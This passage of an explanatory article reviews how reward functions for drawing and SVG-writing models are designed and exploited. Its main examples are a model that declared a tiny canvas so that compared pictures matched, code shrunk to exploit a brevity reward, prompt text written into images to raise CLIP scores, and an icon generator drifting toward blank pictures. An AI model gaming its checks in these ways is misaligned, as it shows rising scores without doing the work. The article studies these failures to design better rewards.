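| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The detector raised realism in every case. Ratings for how well the pictures matched their prompts mostly rose a little, but beauty ratings fell in most cases, partly because the colors were less vivid. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, where two other models rated the pictures.

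The first row complicates the claim that training on the original rewards makes pictures unrealistic. The small model's realism rose with every reward, even without the detector. The large model's realism fell with HPS and Grounding DINO but rose with the other two. Hong and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that these judges fail to remove distorted objects than that training on the judges' scores creates more of them. This is consistent with the score from their own detector, which did not rise meaningfully during training with any of the four original rewards.

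All of these ratings come from models, so they don't show how much better the pictures look to people. The detector was also wrong about 39 of the 202 pairs. Its weights stay fixed during training, so a longer run could lead the drawing model to produce faults that the detector misses. SPIRAL's discriminator, by contrast, kept learning from the agent's latest drawings.

### A model that writes SVG code

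Rodriguez and colleagues trained vision-language models to draw by writing SVG code, one token at a time. They couldn't use gradients as CLIPDraw does, because a small change in the model's weights either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it with another. They instead used reinforcement learning, which needs only the finished picture and its score.

The models first learned from 1.7 million pictures paired with the code that draws them. This stage never showed them their own code drawn, and with complicated pictures they often misplaced shapes or repeated themselves endlessly. In the second stage, each training step used 32 pictures. The model wrote 64 versions of the code for each picture, a renderer drew all 2,048, and the training program scored each drawing against the original. The score combined a pixel comparison, a comparison of image features by a model called DreamSim,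 and a reward for short code.

After 500 such steps, the average pixel error of a model with 7 billion parameters had fallen from 8.6 to 4.0 on a set of difficult pictures. On average, its code went from about 2,800 tokens longer than the original to about 250 tokens longer. Copying suits this kind of training because a scribble can't closely match a picture of something else, but the model's score still rose in some ways that didn't reflect better drawing.

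SVG code states the size of its canvas, and the program used that size to decide how large to draw the picture. The model began to write code with a one-by-one-unit canvas. The program then shrank the original to match, so both pictures lost almost all their detail and the score was high. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always drawing at the original picture's size.

**Ever shorter code.** The reward for brevity was

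$$R_{\text{len}}=1-\left(\frac{\max(0,\;L-L_0/2)}{L_0}\right)^2$$

where *L* is the length of the model's code and $L_0$ that of the original. Code as long as the original gets 0.75, and code half as long gets the full 1. Anything shorter also gets 1, so nothing in this term stops the code from shrinking further. In some runs it kept shrinking until the output became unusable. A penalty for code below half the original length was one possible remedy, but the researchers had more success giving the term a weight of only 0.1 at first and raising it gradually.

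In a second task, the model received only a text description, and CLIP scored the drawing against it. SVG has a command for displaying text, and the model used it to write the prompt across the picture. CLIPDraw, also optimizing for CLIP's score, had formed letters out of curves. The researchers now delete text commands before rendering the picture, and they have added a larger vision-language model as a second judge. Deleting the commands doesn't remove letters drawn as shapes, so whether that exploit works depends on whether the second judge penalizes it.

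Only the last exploit relied on a weakness in what a neural network recognizes. The tiny canvas exploited how the program prepared the pictures for comparison, and the short code exploited a formula. Even a perfect judge of pictures would not have prevented the canvas trick, because it would have received two tiny pictures that really were alike.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. In a comparison over 150 steps, the reward rose further without the penalty. They argue that the rules of SVG and the original picture already limit what the model can usefully write. Removing such a penalty should raise the reward whether or not the drawings improve. But the copies also did better on measures outside the reward, so omitting the penalty evidently did no serious harm in that task.

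The description task has no original picture to compare with, so its results depend much more on the judge. The model, Qwen3-8B, can't take images as input. It learned from about 16,000 captions and the scores of its own drawings. On captions of everyday photographs, the average rating of how well a drawing fitted its caption rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. The rating came from a large model in the Qwen2.5 family, and so did part of the reward. The rating and the reward may miss the same flaws, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. CLIP's score also rose, from 22.5 to 24.4, but CLIP had been part of the reward too.

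*Reason-SVG* (Xing, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a plan before the code, starting with a rough concept and ending with colors. It keeps the KL penalty. The reward combines a test of whether the code can be drawn, a CLIP score, an HPS score and a check on the plan. The check only tests for the markers that should surround the plan, so an empty or irrelevant plan could pass. The model's answers grew longer during training because longer and more structured ones tended to get higher rewards. HPS also gives little protection against misshapen objects, judging by its 53% result in Hong and colleagues' test.

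### Scoring a sketch with questions

A single score for a whole picture doesn't reveal which details are missing. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *StableSketcher*, broke the score into questions. For a sketch of a fish, the program might ask which animal it shows, how many lines are on its body and whether the background is white. A question-answering model looks at the sketch, and the reward is

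$$R=\tfrac12 R_{\text{object}}+\tfrac12 R_{\text{style}}$$

where each term is the share of questions of that kind with the expected answer. If three of four questions about the fish and both questions about the style come out right, the reward is 0.875.

Park and colleagues used Stable Diffusion as the generator, which tends to add shading and detail when the prompt asks for a simple sketch. They first trained it on 3,000 sketches of 30 kinds of object, drawn by 12 volunteers who weren't art students and who spent 40 to 60 seconds on each sketch. They then applied reinforcement learning, treating each step of noise removal as a decision that could raise or lower the final score.

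The question-answering model at first answered only 61% of the questions about sketches correctly, so many of its rewards would have been wrong. Training it on such questions raised its accuracy to 89%. The training material included 1,693 machine-made pictures in the wrong style, with color, shading or too much detail, which gave the model practice in recognizing what the generator should avoid.

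Forty-six people then ranked pictures from five versions of the system, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst.

| Version | Looks like a sketch | Fits the prompt | Looks drawn by a person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 1.5, main network trained on sketches | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5, image decoder trained as well | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
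| With reinforcement learning added | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

People preferred the version trained on the judge's answers, including when judging only how well a sketch fitted its prompt. This is good evidence that the reward had not led to pictures that satisfied only the question-answering model. Most of the progress had come earlier, from training on human sketches. The study covered ten pictures per version for each criterion, all of kinds the system had trained on. People ranked the sketches but did not have to identify them.

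A list of questions also covers only what someone thought to ask. A drawing of a fish with two tails could get full marks for having the right number of lines and a white background.

### Rewards for each added part

Akten and Grierson's program scored complete drawings, so its scores didn't directly show which strokes had helped. In *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) reward a model after every part it adds. The model receives a picture of the drawing so far and a description of the next part, such as "two angled rear legs", then outputs the coordinates of the new curves.

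The training data are sketches that another program had made and that Gemini 3.0 Pro had divided into two to five labeled parts. After each part, the program compares the unfinished drawing with the reference sketch reduced to the same parts. DreamSim supplies the similarity. Each attempt is then compared with other attempts at the same stage:

$$A_g^t=\frac{r_g^t-\text{mean}(r^t)}{\text{std}(r^t)}$$

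where $r_g^t$ is the reward of attempt *g* after part *t*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that stage. A horse with a good body and a bad tail therefore gets credit for the body.

The reward also includes a term for the number of curves:

$$r_{\text{count}}=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{|N_0-N|}{N_0}\Big)$$

where *N* is the number of curves in the finished drawing and $N_0$ the number in the reference. Half as many curves cost 0.5, and so do one and a half times as many. Du and colleagues added the term because GRPO tends to favor long answers. It also avoids the flaw in Rodriguez and colleagues' reward for brevity, since a drawing can't gain by having fewer curves than the reference.

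In a test with a small model, rewarding each part gave an average score of 0.298 on Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts. Rewarding only the finished drawing gave 0.286, and writing the whole drawing in one go gave 0.281. These differences are hard to interpret on their own, but the researchers also asked people online to choose between two sketches at a time, collecting 3,092 choices. People usually preferred the full system's sketches to those from the same model without reinforcement learning, and to those from each of three other systems.

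Like the copying task, this training used a reference for every drawing and no KL penalty. A reference leaves much less room for reward hacking, but someone has to supply one for every training prompt. Du and colleagues had 35,000 sketches, but they covered only 15 kinds of object.

### Icons that must not become blank

Amazon's Alexa+ devices show small animated line drawings during conversations. *From Handcrafted to Generative* (Sequeira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained FLUX.2 [klein], an open image generator, to draw them. Redrawing a detailed picture as a small icon with thick lines makes neighboring lines run together into solid patches. This happened to roughly 85% of the model's pictures before this training.

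No collection of suitable icons existed to train on, so the researchers built a reward. A measuring program marks every place where lines would touch or nearly touch. Some of these contacts are intended, such as the point where a pair of scissors crosses, so a small classifier decides which ones are defects. To train the classifier, a person labeled 3,836 of these places in 682 icons. On new icons, it missed 35% of the defects and wrongly flagged 28% of the intended contacts.

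If *n* is the number of defects, the score for spacing is

$$\sigma=\frac{2}{1+n}-1-\min\big(2,\;0.5\max(0,n-3)\big)$$

which gives 1 for no defects, 0 for one and −0.5 for three. A blank page has no lines and therefore no defects. In early training runs, the generator moved in that direction, making nearly empty pictures or shrinking the icon into a corner.

The researchers added a penalty for pictures with too little black and made it grow steadily as the picture got emptier. An earlier version gave every picture below a threshold the same penalty. When all eight pictures for a prompt fell below the threshold, they got the same score, so training could not steer the generator toward the less bad ones.

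The generator could also have got a perfect spacing score by drawing two clean lines unrelated to the prompt. To prevent this, a vision-language model checks whether the picture shows the requested object. If it does, the spacing score counts in full and the picture gets up to three more points. If not, the spacing score counts for only 30% and the picture loses a point. A perfectly spaced drawing of the wrong object therefore gets −0.7, while a crowded drawing of a skillet with three defects can still get a positive score when the prompt asks for a skillet. The spacing score still counts for 30% so that the generator can learn about spacing from prompts it always gets wrong.

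Training also used a KL penalty (β = 0.08). On 1,000 new prompts, the share of pictures that passed a check for merged lines rose from 15.7% to 58.7%. Prompting the untrained model for widely spaced lines did not help, with 13.7% passing. Claude Opus 4.6 did the check and had no part in the reward, so the generator could not have learned its particular weaknesses.

The pass rate measures only whether separate lines stayed separate, which Claude judged by comparing each picture with its thick-lined version. One published failure is a soccer ball that the trained model simplified until it no longer looked like one, and a similarly unrecognizable picture could pass if its lines were well separated. Results on the reward's own check of the object improved during training, but the generator was trained to satisfy that check. Designers review the icons before Amazon uses them, and their acceptance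 rate would be a more useful figure.

### How well the judges see drawings

A reward based on questions depends on the judge correctly identifying what is in a drawing. *SEA* tested this with volunteers' sketches. People had marked which expected parts, such as a zebra's ears or a bicycle's spokes, appeared in each sketch, and vision-language models had to do the same. The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, gives the share of missing parts that a model marked as present.

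| Model | Accuracy | Parts present that it found | Missing parts that it marked as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 83% | about 10% |
| Molmo 7B | 81.2% | 95% | about 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.2% | 78% | about 16% |
| InternVL3 8B | 78.9% | 89% | about 39% |
| PaliGemma2 3B | 62.4% | 81% | about 71% |
| SmolVLM 500M | 52.6% | 35% | about 15% |

About 64% of the parts in the test were present, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right more often than PaliGemma2. For training, marking a missing part as present is a more serious error than the reverse, because a generator that is rewarded for a zebra's stripes without drawing them isn't pushed to add them. Molmo makes this error nearly three times as often as Qwen2.5-VL, although their accuracy is almost the same.

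Kaggle's 2025 contest "Drawing with LLMs" ranked programs that turn descriptions into SVG drawings, with PaliGemma as one of the judges. The score combined PaliGemma's answers to questions about each drawing with an aesthetic score, and penalized drawings that contained detectable text. The penalty discourages programs from writing the answer into the picture, as Rodriguez and colleagues' model had done, but it can't correct PaliGemma's mistakes about the drawing. *SEA* tested a small version of PaliGemma on different questions, and other versions may be more accurate. An aesthetic score doesn't necessarily make up for PaliGemma's mistakes, since the Aesthetic Score in Hong and colleagues' test rated the faulty picture higher in 118 of 202 pairs.

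The models tested in *SEA* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The test also used sketches by people who were trying to draw the object, whereas a generator learns most from its highest-scoring pictures, which tend to include the judge's mistakes. Even GPT-4o's mistakes, 10% in the test, could therefore make up a much larger share of those pictures.
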